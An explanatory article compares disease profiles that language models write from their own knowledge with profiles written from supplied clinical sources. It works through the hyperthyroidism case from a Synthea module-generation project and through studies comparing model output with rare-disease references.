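# Medical content written by language models: clinical guidelines versus the model's own knowledge

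## What a disease profile is and two ways a model can write one

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can describe almost any disease on request. A model can write the description from what it learned in training, or from a clinical guideline or other source that someone gives it. The two descriptions may look alike but differ in accuracy, in whether they cite sources, and in the figures they give for how often a symptom occurs or how many cases a test misses.

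A *disease profile* is a list of statements describing a disease: how common it is, its causes, symptoms, tests, treatments and outcomes, with figures where possible. Kramer, Mathur and colleagues (2025) use the term this way in *Leveraging Generative AI to Enhance Synthea Module Development*. They work at MITRE, a not-for-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. Their profiles cover twelve topics: incidence and prevalence, risk factors, lifestyle, screening, progression, symptoms, diagnostic criteria, treatments, treatment outcomes, follow-up, complications and prognosis. They asked the model for 30 to 60 numbered points, most of them a sentence or two long. Their profile of hyperthyroidism, an overactive thyroid gland, lists heart palpitations as occurring in 80% of cases. Yan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition*, divided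 the material differently. They had four models write profiles in ten sections, with separate places for a disease's synonyms, subtypes and experimental treatments.

### Who uses a profile, and who needs numbers

Patient information contains much of the same content in less precise language. Most readers of a leaflet need only learn that people with an overactive thyroid "often" have palpitations, because they want to know whether the symptom fits the disease.

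A simulator needs numbers in place of vague words. Synthea, the open-source program for which Kramer and colleagues wrote their profiles, generates medical records for fictional people so that researchers and software developers can work without exposing real patients' data. Each disease has a module, a chart of states (healthy, ill, tested, treated) and the transitions between them. At each time step, the module determines whether an event happens to each simulated person. *Generation of a Realistic Synthetic Laryngeal Cancer Cohort for AI Applications* describes a set-up with a time step of one week. Where the path forks at random, each branch has a probability, and the probabilities must add up to 100%. If four in five patients are to have palpitations, someone has to write 0.8 on one branch and 0.2 on the other. Kramer and colleagues' prompt, the written instruction to the model, therefore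 told it to avoid vague words and give percentages, probabilities or numeric ranges.

Guidelines do not supply all these numbers. According to *The validity of synthetic clinical data*, an evaluation of Synthea, modules base the steps of care on clinical guidelines but base the projected outcomes on published research or clinical experts' opinions. The chosen figures then affect every record the module produces.

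Diagnostic software needs numbers too, because it infers diseases from findings. *Testing the Decision Support Tool for Responsible Pain Management* describes two early programs, INTERNIST-1 and its successor Quick Medical Reference, which stored a score for each finding in each disease, on a scale from rarely seen to always seen. The Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of clinical abnormalities for rare diseases, also records how often findings occur, but more precisely. According to *Expansion of the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) knowledge base and resources* (Köhler, Carmody and colleagues, 2018), its curators prefer an exact count, then a percentage, and use a word only when they have neither. Each word stands for a fixed range, such as 80–99% of cases for "very frequent" and 30–79% for "frequent". The entry for Marfan syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue, lists one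 deformity of the hip socket at 113/146, or 77%. "Frequent" would also be correct, but it would not distinguish 77% from 30%.

Programs can use such entries in calculations. *Leveraging clinical intuition to improve accuracy of phenotype-driven prioritization* (Beckwith, Danis and colleagues, 2024) describes LIRICAL, which ranks genetic diseases by comparing how probable a patient's features are with and without each disease. Yan and colleagues wrote their profiles of 1,320 rare diseases for this general kind of software, aiming to replace part of the slow expert work that such knowledge bases usually require.

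### Four figures that recur in every profile

Many of the numbers in a profile are of four types, which an invented example can define. Suppose 1,000 people take a blood test for a disease, and doctors then use a reliable method to find out who has it.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Test negative | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

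StatPearls' *Diagnostic Testing Accuracy* (2023) defines *sensitivity* as the share of people with a condition who test positive, which here is 90 out of 100, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition who test negative, which here is 855 out of 900, or 95%. Each figure uses only one column of the table. The chance that a person with a positive result is ill is a separate figure, which comes from the top row (90 out of 135, or about 67%). It depends on how common the disease is, and Bayes' rule is the formula for calculating it.

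*Prevalence* is the share of a population that has a disease at a given time. In the table, it is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. *Incidence* is the rate at which new cases arise, and the table cannot show it because measuring it requires following people over time. If doctors followed the 900 healthy people for a year and nine of them fell ill, the incidence would be 1% a year.

Incidence and prevalence can differ widely. The National Library of Medicine's *Finding and Using Health Statistics* gives the example of HIV in 2021, when 1.5 million people worldwide became infected and 38.4 million were living with the virus. That is an incidence of 19 per 100,000 people and a prevalence of 486 per 100,000. Prevalence can even rise while incidence falls, if treatment keeps people alive longer. A profile that gives a correct number but confuses incidence with prevalence is badly wrong.

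### Writing from intrinsic knowledge

*Intrinsic knowledge* is what a model can state from its training alone, without a supplied source. Researchers also call it parametric knowledge because it resides in the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. The model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in a large body of text, and the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. Every document that mentions palpitations near "hyperthyroidism" pushes the weights in roughly the same direction, and the association remains when the model no longer has access to the documents. When a user asks for a profile, the model generates it piece by piece from those weights. It generates percentages the same way, so they need not match a figure in any particular study.

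How well a model recalls a fact depends in part on how often the fact appears in its training text. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, could measure this in nanochat, a family of small models, because its training collection of about 97 million web documents is public. They counted the documents that answered each of a set of general-knowledge questions, then asked the models those questions without giving them a source. The larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate on questions with more than fifty answering documents as on questions with one to five. The smallest models answered almost nothing correctly, however common the answer was.

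The pattern comes from small models answering general-knowledge questions, which is a different task from a commercial model describing a thyroid disorder. Still, it suggests that a frequency from a single trial, or any figure for a rare disease, is harder for a model to recall than the name of a standard drug. *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (2024) also lists rarely mentioned facts as a weak point of knowledge stored in a model's weights. It adds that such knowledge quickly goes out of date, which matters here because medical guidelines change.

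Training normally leaves no record of which document stated what, and most developers keep their training text private. Publishing it would solve only part of the problem. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training text is fully open and contains about 3.2 billion documents. The tool finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and that text within seconds. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of the answer or as a citation for it. The same phrase may occur in many places, and the model may have formed the association from documents that use different words.

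Developers can train a model to link facts to their sources. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) was an early attempt to make a model name the training documents behind its answers. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to real-world text such as Wikipedia and scientific papers. They attached a title to every document and then generated practice questions that went from title to fact and from fact to title. The practice questions raised citation precision on every task, by up to 30 percentage points, compared with attaching titles alone. A model without such training writes a reference the way it writes everything else, as a probable sequence of words.

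### Writing from supplied sources

*Grounding* means giving a model source text and asking it to write from that text. The simplest method is to paste the full text of a few *curated sources* into the prompt along with the request. Curated sources are documents that people have chosen for their reliability, such as a clinical guideline or an expert review. Kramer and colleagues used this method for their second hyperthyroidism profile. The method requires someone who knows which documents to trust, and the documents have to fit within the amount of text that the model can take in at once.

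In *retrieval*, software selects passages from a collection of documents and gives them to the model. *Large Language Models for Disease Diagnosis* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design. A program converts every passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the user's question. It then finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's and adds them to the prompt. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

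Retrieval can draw on thousands of guidelines or on the open web, while pasting is limited to a handful of documents. But Yan and colleagues point out that retrieval is only as reliable as the collection and the search behind it, and that it isn't guaranteed to find the most relevant evidence. A retrieved passage can also lack the table heading or earlier paragraph that specified which patients its figures describe. Pasting in the entire guideline keeps that context, although the model may still overlook it.

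Access to outside text affects how many references a model gives. Of the four models that Yan and colleagues used, DeepSeek R1 had no web search through its programming interface at the time, and its profiles contained no references. The other three gave between about 14 and 20 per disease.

The model still has its intrinsic knowledge with either method. When Gu and colleagues gave one of the larger nanochat models a passage that contained the answer, its share of exactly correct answers to a set of Google search questions rose from 25% to 50%. But even with the right passage, models did better on questions whose answers had also appeared in their training text, and irrelevant passages lowered their accuracy. A grounded profile is therefore likely to mix lines from the guideline with lines from the model's weights. A reader can tell them apart only if each line has a correct reference.

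### True, supported, checkable

People who ask whether a model-written profile is "reliable" may be asking whether a statement in it is true, whether a source supports it, or whether the reader can check it. The answers can differ, as the invented blood test shows if we treat the 1,000 people as the subjects of a published study.

A profile might give the test's sensitivity as 90%, which is true of the people in the study, but name no source. A reader who doubts the figure then has to find the study themselves. Another profile might cite the study correctly by author, journal and year but wrongly give the sensitivity as 95%, which is the specificity reported in the study. This error would pass a hurried check, because a reader who searched the paper for "95%" would find it.

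An old guideline can cause a different mismatch. Suppose a ten-year-old guideline puts the prevalence of the disease at 10%, but better treatment has since kept more patients alive and raised the prevalence to 14%. A model working from the guideline writes 10% and cites it. The source fully supports that figure, but the figure is now wrong. The model grounded its statement correctly, so the error comes from the choice of document.

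How easily a statement can be checked depends on the reader as well as the text. A nurse with five minutes to spare can do little with a reference to a 300-page guideline that gives no page number, even if the guideline fully supports the statement. An exact reference makes a false statement easy to catch, which is a reason to want references even from a model whose accuracy nobody has measured.

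Researchers who test citations separate some of these questions. Huang and colleagues note that models can answer correctly and still invent references, and they score the correctness of an answer separately from the quality of its citations. For long answers, they measure the share of citations that support the claims attached to them and the share of claims that the citations fully support. Neither score depends on whether the cited document is right. Liu and colleagues leave that judgement to the user. In one of their examples, an OLMo model generates the claim that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and their tool displays training documents with the same words. The user can then open the original web page and judge the claim there, because words can mislead out of context and some websites are unreliable.

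## The hyperthyroidism case: one disease described with and without sources

In July 2025, Kramer and colleagues published two hyperthyroidism profiles as one step in a project on using language models to write Synthea modules. The model wrote the first profile from its own knowledge. For the second, the team gave it three clinical texts and then edited the result. They printed both profiles in full, so readers can compare them line by line, but they did not design the work to test the value of sources.

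### Why the team needed a profile

Synthea had fewer than 90 validated modules at the time. Clinicians and Synthea specialists write them together, which is slow because few people know both medicine and the software. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the US agency that oversees public health insurance for older and poorer people, paid for the research because it wants realistic simulated insurance claims. *The validity of synthetic clinical data* describes a Synthea population of more than a million fictional Massachusetts residents. Synthea is still in use, and Brown University's *Synthea Modules Used in the Generation of SyntheticRI 2026* lists the modules behind a recent dataset.

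Kramer and colleagues first gave three models a two-sentence prompt asking for a finished hyperthyroidism module. GPT-4o's module gave the disease to the entire population at birth because it had no delay after the starting state. Syntax errors in Gemini 1.5 Pro's module left its states unconnected, and all three models wrote wrong codes for diagnoses and drugs. The team then split the task into two steps, in which a model first writes a disease profile and a model then turns that profile into a module. Doctors can read and correct a profile without knowing how Synthea works.

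The team chose hyperthyroidism because Synthea had no module for it, its treatment is complex, and doctors have documented it well. The thyroid gland makes two hormones, thyroxine (T4) and triiodothyronine (T3). The pituitary gland, at the base of the brain, stimulates the thyroid with thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), and releases less TSH when thyroid hormone in the blood is too high. *Overt* hyperthyroidism means low TSH with high T4 or T3. *Subclinical* hyperthyroidism means low TSH with normal T4 and T3. The most common cause is Graves' disease, in which antibodies stimulate the gland. Other causes are toxic nodular goitre, in which lumps in the gland make too much hormone, and thyroiditis, an inflammation that releases stored hormone.

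### The first profile

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in June 2024, wrote 36 numbered statements without any source. They cover prevalence, causes, symptoms, tests, treatments and long-term complications, and most contain a figure. One statement gives probabilities for thirteen symptoms, from palpitations (80–90%) to atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat (5–10%). Nearly all the figures are ranges, usually ten percentage points wide. Several resemble figures in the sample profile of an unnamed disease that the team's printed prompt includes as a style example.

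The team showed the profile to several physicians employed by MITRE. Most thought it covered all the major points, at least superficially. Some feedback was that it was simplistic and did not capture how complicated treatment is. One physician pointed out that it had no citations. Another found the percentages mostly plausible but thought some were wrong, and suspected that the model had taken sensitivities and specificities from papers that measured them in one context and reused them in another.

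That last suspicion is the most interesting comment and the hardest to follow up. Kramer and colleagues do not report which figures the physician doubted, how many physicians took part, or whether any specialised in thyroid disease.

### The second profile

For the next attempt, the team added what they call validated disease guidelines to the prompt, though none of the three texts is itself a guideline. *Hyperthyroidism* is a chapter in StatPearls, an online reference work for clinicians. Lee and Pearce's *Hyperthyroidism* (2023) is a review in the medical journal *JAMA*. Subramanian's *The Latest Guidance in Managing Thyroid Disease* (2022) summarises several guidelines for the magazine of the Society for Endocrinology, a British body. It gives no incidence figures and describes mainly British practice, while the prompt told the model to focus on the United States.

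The team started every line of source text with a label giving the document number and line number. The prompt required the model to cite, for each point in the profile, the label of the line that the information came from. A reviewer could then trace any figure to its source sentence.

People then calculated the incidence figures by hand and added a background section and lists of assumptions and abbreviations. The final profile has 45 numbered statements, which the team calls "requirements": 15 on incidence, 7 on symptoms, 8 on testing, 11 on treatment and 4 on patients whose disease stays uncontrolled. Its title credits both "Curated Knowledge and Clinical Expertise". The table compares its main figures with those of the first profile.

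| Item | First profile (no sources) | Second profile (sources and human editing) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Prevalence 0.5–1% | Lifetime risk of overt disease 3% for women, 0.5% for men |
| Women compared with men | 5–10 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| Age | Most common at 20–50 | Yearly incidence 50% higher after 60 |
| Graves' disease, share of cases | 65% | 75% at ages 15–60, 64% after 60 |
| Toxic nodular goitre, share of cases | 25% (two types, 15% and 10%) | 17.5% at ages 15–60, 30% after 60 |
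| Thyroiditis, share of cases | 5% | 7.5% at ages 15–60, 6% after 60 |
| Palpitations | 80–90% | 80% |
| Weight loss | 60–70% | 70% |
| Heat intolerance | 50–60% | 60%, with increased sweating |
| Tremor | 60–70% | 50%, with fatigue or weakness |
| Diarrhoea or frequent bowel movements | 20–30% | 25% |
| Remission of Graves' disease on drugs | 30–50% after 12–18 months | 45% after 15 months |
| Relapse after stopping the drugs | 50–70% | 40% within one year, 60% within five |
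| Cure by removing the thyroid | 90–100% | 95% |

Most of the second profile's values for symptoms and treatments fall inside the first profile's ranges, and several are exactly in the middle. This may mean that the model's own knowledge was already good on these points, or that the figures never came from the sources. StatPearls and Subramanian give no percentages for palpitations, heat intolerance or tremor, so the symptom figures must come from Lee and Pearce, the model's own knowledge or the editors.

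The figures for beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart and calm tremor, make the last two origins look more likely. In the first profile, beta-blockers relieve symptoms in 70–80% of cases, while in the second, 75% of patients take them. The second figure is the midpoint of the earlier range, but it now measures how many patients take the drugs rather than how many of those taking them get relief. A Synthea module would model the two differently.

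The second profile's clearest advantage is its account of what happens to a patient over time. The first profile lists the tests, while the second also gives their order. If a test for Graves' antibodies is normal, the patient has a scan that measures how much radioactive iodine the thyroid absorbs, or an ultrasound if she is pregnant or breastfeeding. This sequence closely follows StatPearls. The share of Graves' patients with a positive antibody test, given as 90–95% in the first profile and 98% in the second, was apparently changed to match StatPearls too. The second profile also describes what follows when a treatment fails, including the shares of patients who repeat radioactive iodine and who go on to surgery. The physicians had complained that the first profile lacked this kind of detail.

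### How the team calculated the incidence figures

The module needs a risk for each cause of hyperthyroidism in each sex and age group. The profile the model wrote from the sources did not give these risks clearly, so people calculated them. Kramer and colleagues published their assumptions and results but not the calculations, which can be reconstructed.

They assumed that 3% of women develop overt hyperthyroidism during their lives, and that the yearly rate is 50% higher after the age of 60 than between 15 and 60. They left out children because the disease is rare before 15. The younger age band lasts 45 years. The profile does not give a length for the older band, but 20 years reproduces the printed figures. If *r* is the yearly rate between 15 and 60, then:

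45*r* + (20 × 1.5*r*) = 75*r* = 3%

The yearly rate is therefore 0.04%, or 40 new cases per 100,000 women, rising to 60 per 100,000 after age 60. The lower rate adds up to 1.8% over 45 years, and the higher rate to 1.2% over 20 years.

The team then divided these two risks among the causes. For ages 15 to 60, they assumed 75% Graves' disease, 17.5% toxic nodular goitre and 7.5% thyroiditis. After 60, they assumed that nodular goitre doubles relative to the other causes, which makes the ratio 75:35:7.5, or 64%, 30% and 6%.

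| Women | Ages 15–60, calculated | Printed | Over 60, calculated | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graves' disease | 1.8% × 75% = 1.35% | 1.35% | 1.2% × 64% = 0.77% | 0.77% |
| Toxic nodular goitre | 1.8% × 17.5% = 0.315% | 0.30% | 1.2% × 30% = 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Thyroiditis | 1.8% × 7.5% = 0.135% | 0.13% | 1.2% × 6% = 0.072% | 0.07% |

The six printed risks add up to 2.98%, which matches the assumed 3% apart from rounding. The same method, starting from a lifetime risk of 0.5%, gives the printed figures for men. The arithmetic is therefore sound, but the figures are only as reliable as the assumptions, and the profile gives no source for any of those assumptions.

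The lifetime risks are the most doubtful. *Management of Graves Disease* (2015), a *JAMA* review, gives the same two figures, 3% of women and 0.5% of men, but for Graves' disease alone. A later paper, *Significance of thyroperoxidase and thyroglobulin antibodies in medically treated Graves' disease*, repeats them. If the team took its figures from this literature, it applied the risk of one cause to all causes of hyperthyroidism combined. Women in the profile have a 2.12% lifetime risk of Graves' disease (1.35% plus 0.77%), about 30% below the published figure. Raising that risk to 3% with the same mix of causes would require the total lifetime risk of hyperthyroidism for women to be about 4.2%.

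This would be a *figure out of context*, a number that was right for one population, threshold or target condition but that someone applied to another. One physician suspected the model of making this mistake in the first profile, and people seem to have made it in the second.

StatPearls, one of the curated sources, also gives reason to doubt the yearly rate. It reports about 80 new cases a year per 100,000 women in a 20-year follow-up of Whickham, an English community. That is twice the profile's rate for women under 60. Rates in England and the United States may differ, partly because dietary iodine affects thyroid disease, but a gap this large needed an explanation.

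Two more requirements change the totals. Requirement 14 doubles the risk for anyone with a risk factor, such as diabetes or a family history of thyroid disease. But the 3% is already an average over all women, including those with risk factors. If a fifth of women had a risk factor, doubling their risk would raise the average to 3.6%. To keep the average at 3%, the team would have had to lower the risk for everyone else.

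Requirement 13 sets the rate of subclinical disease at 1.4 times the rate of overt disease. This ratio matches StatPearls' figures for the United States, 0.7% subclinical and 0.5% overt, but those figures are prevalences, and the profile uses the ratio under incidence. The ratio of new cases equals the ratio of existing cases only if the two conditions last equally long, and the profile gives no reason to think they do.

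### Errors in the rest of the second profile

The most surprising error is that requirement 23 omits TSH from the first blood test for patients with symptoms. It calls only for T3 and free T4 (the part of the hormone not bound to protein), although the profile's own background section defines hyperthyroidism by low TSH. StatPearls recommends measuring TSH, free T4 and T3 together at the start. The flowchart in Subramanian's article, from the British guideline body NICE, begins with TSH and adds the other hormones if the result is abnormal. *Hyperthyroidism* (2025), a review for family doctors, describes low TSH as highly sensitive and highly specific for excess thyroid hormone. The first profile, which the model wrote without sources, correctly began with TSH.

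The omission matters most for subclinical disease, in which T3 and T4 are normal by definition. A module that followed requirement 23 would generate patients diagnosed with subclinical hyperthyroidism but with no abnormal blood result to justify the diagnosis. Anyone who tested diagnostic software on those records would be using cases that no doctor could have diagnosed from the results shown.

The background section also swaps the hormone names, expanding T3 as total thyroxine and FT4 as free triiodothyronine, though the list of abbreviations further down has them right. A reader with medical training would spot the error at once, so it probably does little harm by itself, but it suggests that nobody checked the final text closely.

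Parts of the second profile's treatment section are worse than the first's. For toxic nodular goitre, the first profile lists radioactive iodine as the initial treatment. The second lists surgery for the 20% of these patients with severe disease and gives no initial treatment for the other 80%. The profiles also differ on hypothyroidism, a lack of thyroid hormone that often follows treatment. The first gives a rate of 80–90% after radioactive iodine and adds that everyone who has their thyroid removed needs replacement hormone for life. The second gives a single risk of 85% after either treatment. StatPearls supports the first profile on the need for lifelong hormone replacement after thyroid removal.

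In other places the second profile departs from StatPearls even though the model had the text in front of it:

- StatPearls names toxic multinodular goitre as the most common cause in older adults. The profile attributes 64% of cases after the age of 60 to Graves' disease.
- For remission of Graves' disease on drugs, StatPearls reports 20–30% in an older American study and 50–60% in Europe and Japan. The profile's 45% falls between the two, despite the instruction to focus on the United States.
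- StatPearls gives a cure rate for radioactive iodine in Graves' disease of "up to 85%" at higher doses. In the profile, 85% has become the ordinary rate.

Any of these choices might be defensible. Lee and Pearce may have given the model or the editors better evidence on some points, and a clinician might reasonably prefer a compromise between old American data and newer foreign data. The line labels would have shown what happened, but the printed profile omits them. Only one of the 45 requirements cites a source, and it is not one of the three on the team's list.

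The citation is in requirement 31, which states that 3.5% of people with subclinical disease progress to overt disease each year. It links to a review by Santos Palacios, Pascual-Corrales and Galofre (2012). *Management of Subclinical Hyperthyroidism* divides subclinical disease into a severe grade, with TSH below 0.1, and a mild grade that is three to four times as common. It reports that 2–5% of patients with the severe grade progress each year, a range whose midpoint is 3.5%, and describes the risk for the mild grade as very low. The profile applies the severe grade's figure to everyone. If the mild grade hardly ever progressed, the average for all patients would be below 1% a year.

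However, the review is inconsistent on this point. Further on, Santos Palacios and colleagues state that only 5% of people with subclinical disease progress each year, without separating the grades. A reader who found that sentence first might think 3.5% too low, but more recent data suggest it is too high. *Natural course of subclinical hyperthyroidism in primary care in the Netherlands* followed 11,163 patients for a median of five years, and 8% of them developed overt disease. If 3.5% had progressed each year and no one had recovered, about 16% would have developed it.

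This requirement also leaves out recovery. In the Dutch study 47% of patients recovered, and Santos Palacios and colleagues report that low TSH returns to normal in nearly half of patients. In the profile, people with subclinical disease never recover and are retested until they progress. If a module applied a 3.5% annual progression rate to them for 20 years, about half would develop overt disease.

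### Whether the sources improved the profile

Kramer and colleagues conclude that curated sources significantly improve disease profiles compared with the model's internal knowledge alone. They had good reason to prefer the profile written with sources for their purpose, because it gives the sequence of care in much more detail. But "significantly" is their judgement, since they did not count the errors in either version, ask reviewers to rate the two without knowing which was which, or run a statistical test.

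The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the sources from the effect of the team's work. Between the first profile and the second, the team supplied documents, calculated the incidence figures, wrote out assumptions and limited the disease to three causes. Experts might have improved the first profile just as much with the same effort. A fairer test would compare the model's unedited first and second drafts, but the team did not publish the unedited second draft. Editing may also have made the profile worse. Either the model or an editor could have dropped TSH from the first test, and the published material does not show which.

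The physicians' three complaints about the first profile are a rough test of the second. The second profile largely resolves the complaint that the first was simplistic. As printed, it does not resolve the complaint about citations, although the team notes that the references supplied by the model helped people check its work. It is unknown whether the probabilities improved, because the team does not report asking the same physicians to review the new version, and nobody had listed the doubtful figures in the old one.

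It is also unclear how far the result applies elsewhere. Sources probably add less for a well-documented disease such as hyperthyroidism than for a rare one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and its successors may contain more medical knowledge and also use sources better. The team published only one profile of each type, and the same prompt can produce different figures on another run.

### Why the module scores cannot settle the question

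The scores in the rest of the paper measure how fully a module implements the second profile, not whether the profile is accurate. After a model had turned the profile into a module, Claude checked the module against the profile one requirement at a time. It gave 0 if the module left a requirement out, 1 if the module fully implemented it, and 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 for results in between. The team fed the lowest-scoring items back to the model that had written the module and repeated the process ten times. Modules by two of the three models finished close to 100%.

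Kramer and colleagues call this a test of clinical accuracy, but they explain that it treats the profile as the ground truth. The reviewing model checks whether the module matches the profile and has no instruction to check the profile against medical evidence. In one printed review, a module lost a quarter of a point because it did not give 98% of Graves' patients a positive antibody test. If the profile had listed 58% by mistake, the module would have had to use 58% to avoid that deduction.

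The process can also remove correct medical content. If a model used its own knowledge to write a module in which patients had a TSH test first, that step would conflict with requirement 23, and the reviewer could mark it down and recommend a change. The instructions for writing the module also required every state to be based on a requirement in the profile. Repeated revision would therefore tend to make the module match the profile's errors more closely.

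Consistent scoring does not help with this problem. Before choosing a reviewer, the team had each of three models score three modules five times. Claude's scores for the same module had a standard deviation of 1.5 to 5.3 percentage points, while GPT-4o's scores for one module ranged from 51 to 95. Claude was the more consistent reviewer, but a consistent reviewer with a faulty profile will make the same mistake every time. The team also did not build and score a module from the first profile. If it had, each module's score would have measured agreement with its own profile, so comparing the scores would not have shown which profile was more accurate.

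A Synthea expert examined the two finished modules that had scored near 100% and found that neither was ready for use. Both contained invented medical codes, and Gemini's lacked some transitions between states. The expert was reviewing how the modules worked as software, so was unlikely to catch a wrong remission rate.

Kramer and colleagues also described, but did not carry out, a check that would run a module on a large simulated population and compare the result with real patients. This could expose a wrong incidence, because the simulated population would contain too few or too many people with the disease. They left the check out because generating a large population at every round would have taken too long, and they add that suitable real-world data are hard to obtain. Finding the missing TSH test this way would also require comparing the simulated patients' laboratory records with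 real ones.

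## How the model's own descriptions compare with curated references

The MITRE team scored its modules against a profile it treated as the ground truth. Larger studies have compared models' output with existing expert references, such as guidelines and rare-disease databases. Some cover thousands of diseases, but they usually count any difference from the reference as the model's error. When researchers examined the disagreements, they sometimes found that the reference was outdated, incomplete or mistaken.

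### Accuracy, completeness and concordance

*Accuracy* is the share of a profile's statements that are true. *Completeness* is the share of the necessary information that the profile contains. *Concordance* is agreement with one reference, usually a guideline.

Accuracy, completeness and concordance with a guideline can differ within the same profile. A profile of hyperthyroidism with ten correct statements about symptoms and treatment, but no mention of TSH, would be accurate but of little use for diagnosis. Adding forty statements, five of them wrong, would make it more complete and less accurate. If the profile followed an American guideline where the German one differs, its concordance would depend on which guideline the researchers chose as the reference.

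The studies repeatedly use two measures. *Recall* is the share of the reference's items that the model also gave, and *precision* is the share of the model's items that appear in the reference. Recall roughly indicates how complete the model's answer is, and precision roughly indicates how accurate it is, but only if the reference is correct and complete.

### Expert ratings of four rare diseases

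Yan and colleagues compared their model-written profiles with reports from the National Organization for Rare Disorders (NORD), a US patient organisation whose reports medical experts write and review. Two clinical experts read the NORD report and four model-written profiles for each of four randomly chosen diseases. The diseases were Behçet's syndrome and granulomatosis with polyangiitis, which both inflame the blood vessels; myasthenia gravis, which weakens the muscles; and idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause.

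The experts scored each text without knowing its source, from 1 to 5, on factual accuracy, completeness, usefulness for clinical decisions, and how well it captured the disease's distinctive features. NORD came last on every criterion except accuracy, where it scored below DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The experts found faults in both descriptions of pulmonary fibrosis. NORD's report relied on outdated guidelines and mixed in scarring caused by drugs and radiation, which is a different condition because its cause is known. Claude Sonnet 4's profile described tests that are not available in ordinary practice as if they were routine, including one that measures a protein in fluid washed from the lungs.

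These ratings only partly reflect the models' own knowledge, because three of the four models could search the web. DeepSeek R1 could not, and it was in the top group on all four criteria. A model can therefore write a highly rated profile without consulting sources, at least for some diseases. The study cannot show whether searching helped the other three, because nobody tested the same model with and without it.

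The sample was also very small, at 20 texts and two expert readers, at least one of whom was an author of the study. The readers' agreement was 0.644 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The four diseases are fairly well known for rare ones, so the models may do worse on the rest of the 1,320. The format may have favoured the models, because their instructions required ten sections covering most of what a clinician would look for, and NORD's reports do not consistently follow that plan. The difference in layout could also have helped the readers guess which text was NORD's.

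Profiles that experts rated highly did not always work well in software. The experts put OpenAI's o3 in the top group for completeness. But when Yan and colleagues used the pulmonary fibrosis profiles to identify patients from hospital notes, o3's profile was the worst at separating them from people with other lung diseases. It scored 0.731 at best, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, while every other source scored above 0.8, possibly because its section on symptoms lacked key terms for lung scarring. On the harder task of separating confirmed from suspected cases, o3's profile had the highest average score. Claude Sonnet 4's profiles, which the experts had placed in the middle, gave the best results overall.

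### Symptoms and genes for 10,892 diseases

In *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases*, Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025) tested far more diseases on a narrower task. They gave six models the names of all 10,892 conditions in Orphanet, a European rare-disease database, and asked for the main clinical features and causal genes of each. Software converted the features into terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, which the team compared with Orphanet's lists and those of the ontology's curators.

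The strictest measure was the Jaccard index, the number of terms on both lists divided by the number of different terms across the two. Suppose Orphanet lists 15 features for a disease, the median number, and a model also lists 15, three of which match. The two lists contain 27 different terms, so the index is 3/27, or 0.11. The median index was below 0.10 for all six models. Counting only the features that Orphanet marks as frequent or more common made little difference, with medians of 0.11 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.09 for GPT-4o.

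This measure is strict because a slightly broader or narrower term counts as a complete miss. When related terms received partial credit, the two commercial models had median similarity scores of about 0.55 and the four open models about 0.40. The models often came close to the right feature without naming it exactly.

The models did better on genes than on symptoms, with a median recall for genes of 0.64 for Claude and 0.61 for GPT-4o. Groza and colleagues suggest that genes are easier because each has one standard symbol, while writers describe the same symptom in many ways. Precision was lower than recall for every model, so the models also named many genes that the references do not list.

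The team then replaced the disease lists in LIRICAL, the ranking program, with each model's lists and ran it on more than 8,000 published patient descriptions covering about 500 diseases. With Claude's lists, the program found the right disease about as often as with Orphanet's, but less often than with the lists of the ontology's curators. A ranking program can find the right disease despite such low overlap because the patient's features only have to fit that disease better than the others, and closely related terms can be enough for that.

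Despite this result, the models were poor at diagnosis. When Groza and colleagues gave them the same patients' features directly, the models rarely listed the right disease among their top ten suggestions in more than 10% of cases. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports a similar gap between language models and traditional rare-disease software on 5,213 published cases.

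Some of the disagreement came from gaps in Orphanet, which lists clinical features for only 4,281 of its 10,892 diseases, and lists them incompletely even for those. To test this, the team looked at features that the commercial models had assigned to body systems for which Orphanet listed nothing under that disease. The team expected many of these to be invented and checked 130 by hand. They found published evidence for 42.3%, and another 27.0% were already in OMIM, a separate catalogue of genetic diseases, so more than two-thirds of the sample were valid features missing from Orphanet. The remaining 30.7% were invalid.

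A broader automatic search of abstracts on PubMed, the main index of medical papers, gave less favourable results. For the typical disease, it found no support for any of the new features a model had added. The full text of some papers may contain the evidence, but a curator would need to check these additions before accepting them.

Groza and colleagues also found no meaningful correlation between how common a disease is and how well the models described it. This seems to conflict with the nanochat experiments, in which models recalled frequently mentioned facts better. However, a disease's prevalence is a poor substitute for the number of documents about it, because every disease in Orphanet is rare and some very rare diseases have a large literature. The models are also old, and four of the six were fairly small open models. Groza and colleagues describe their results as a possible lower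 bound.

### Agreement with recommendations on preventive care

Many comparisons with guidelines are too small to rank models. Gieser, Pudasaini and Müller (2025), in *Comparing German medical guidelines with recommendations by large language models*, asked ChatGPT and Perplexity 34 questions about haemolytic uraemic syndrome, a rare disease that damages children's kidneys. ChatGPT agreed closely with the German guideline on 70.59% of the questions and Perplexity on 67.65%, a difference of one question.

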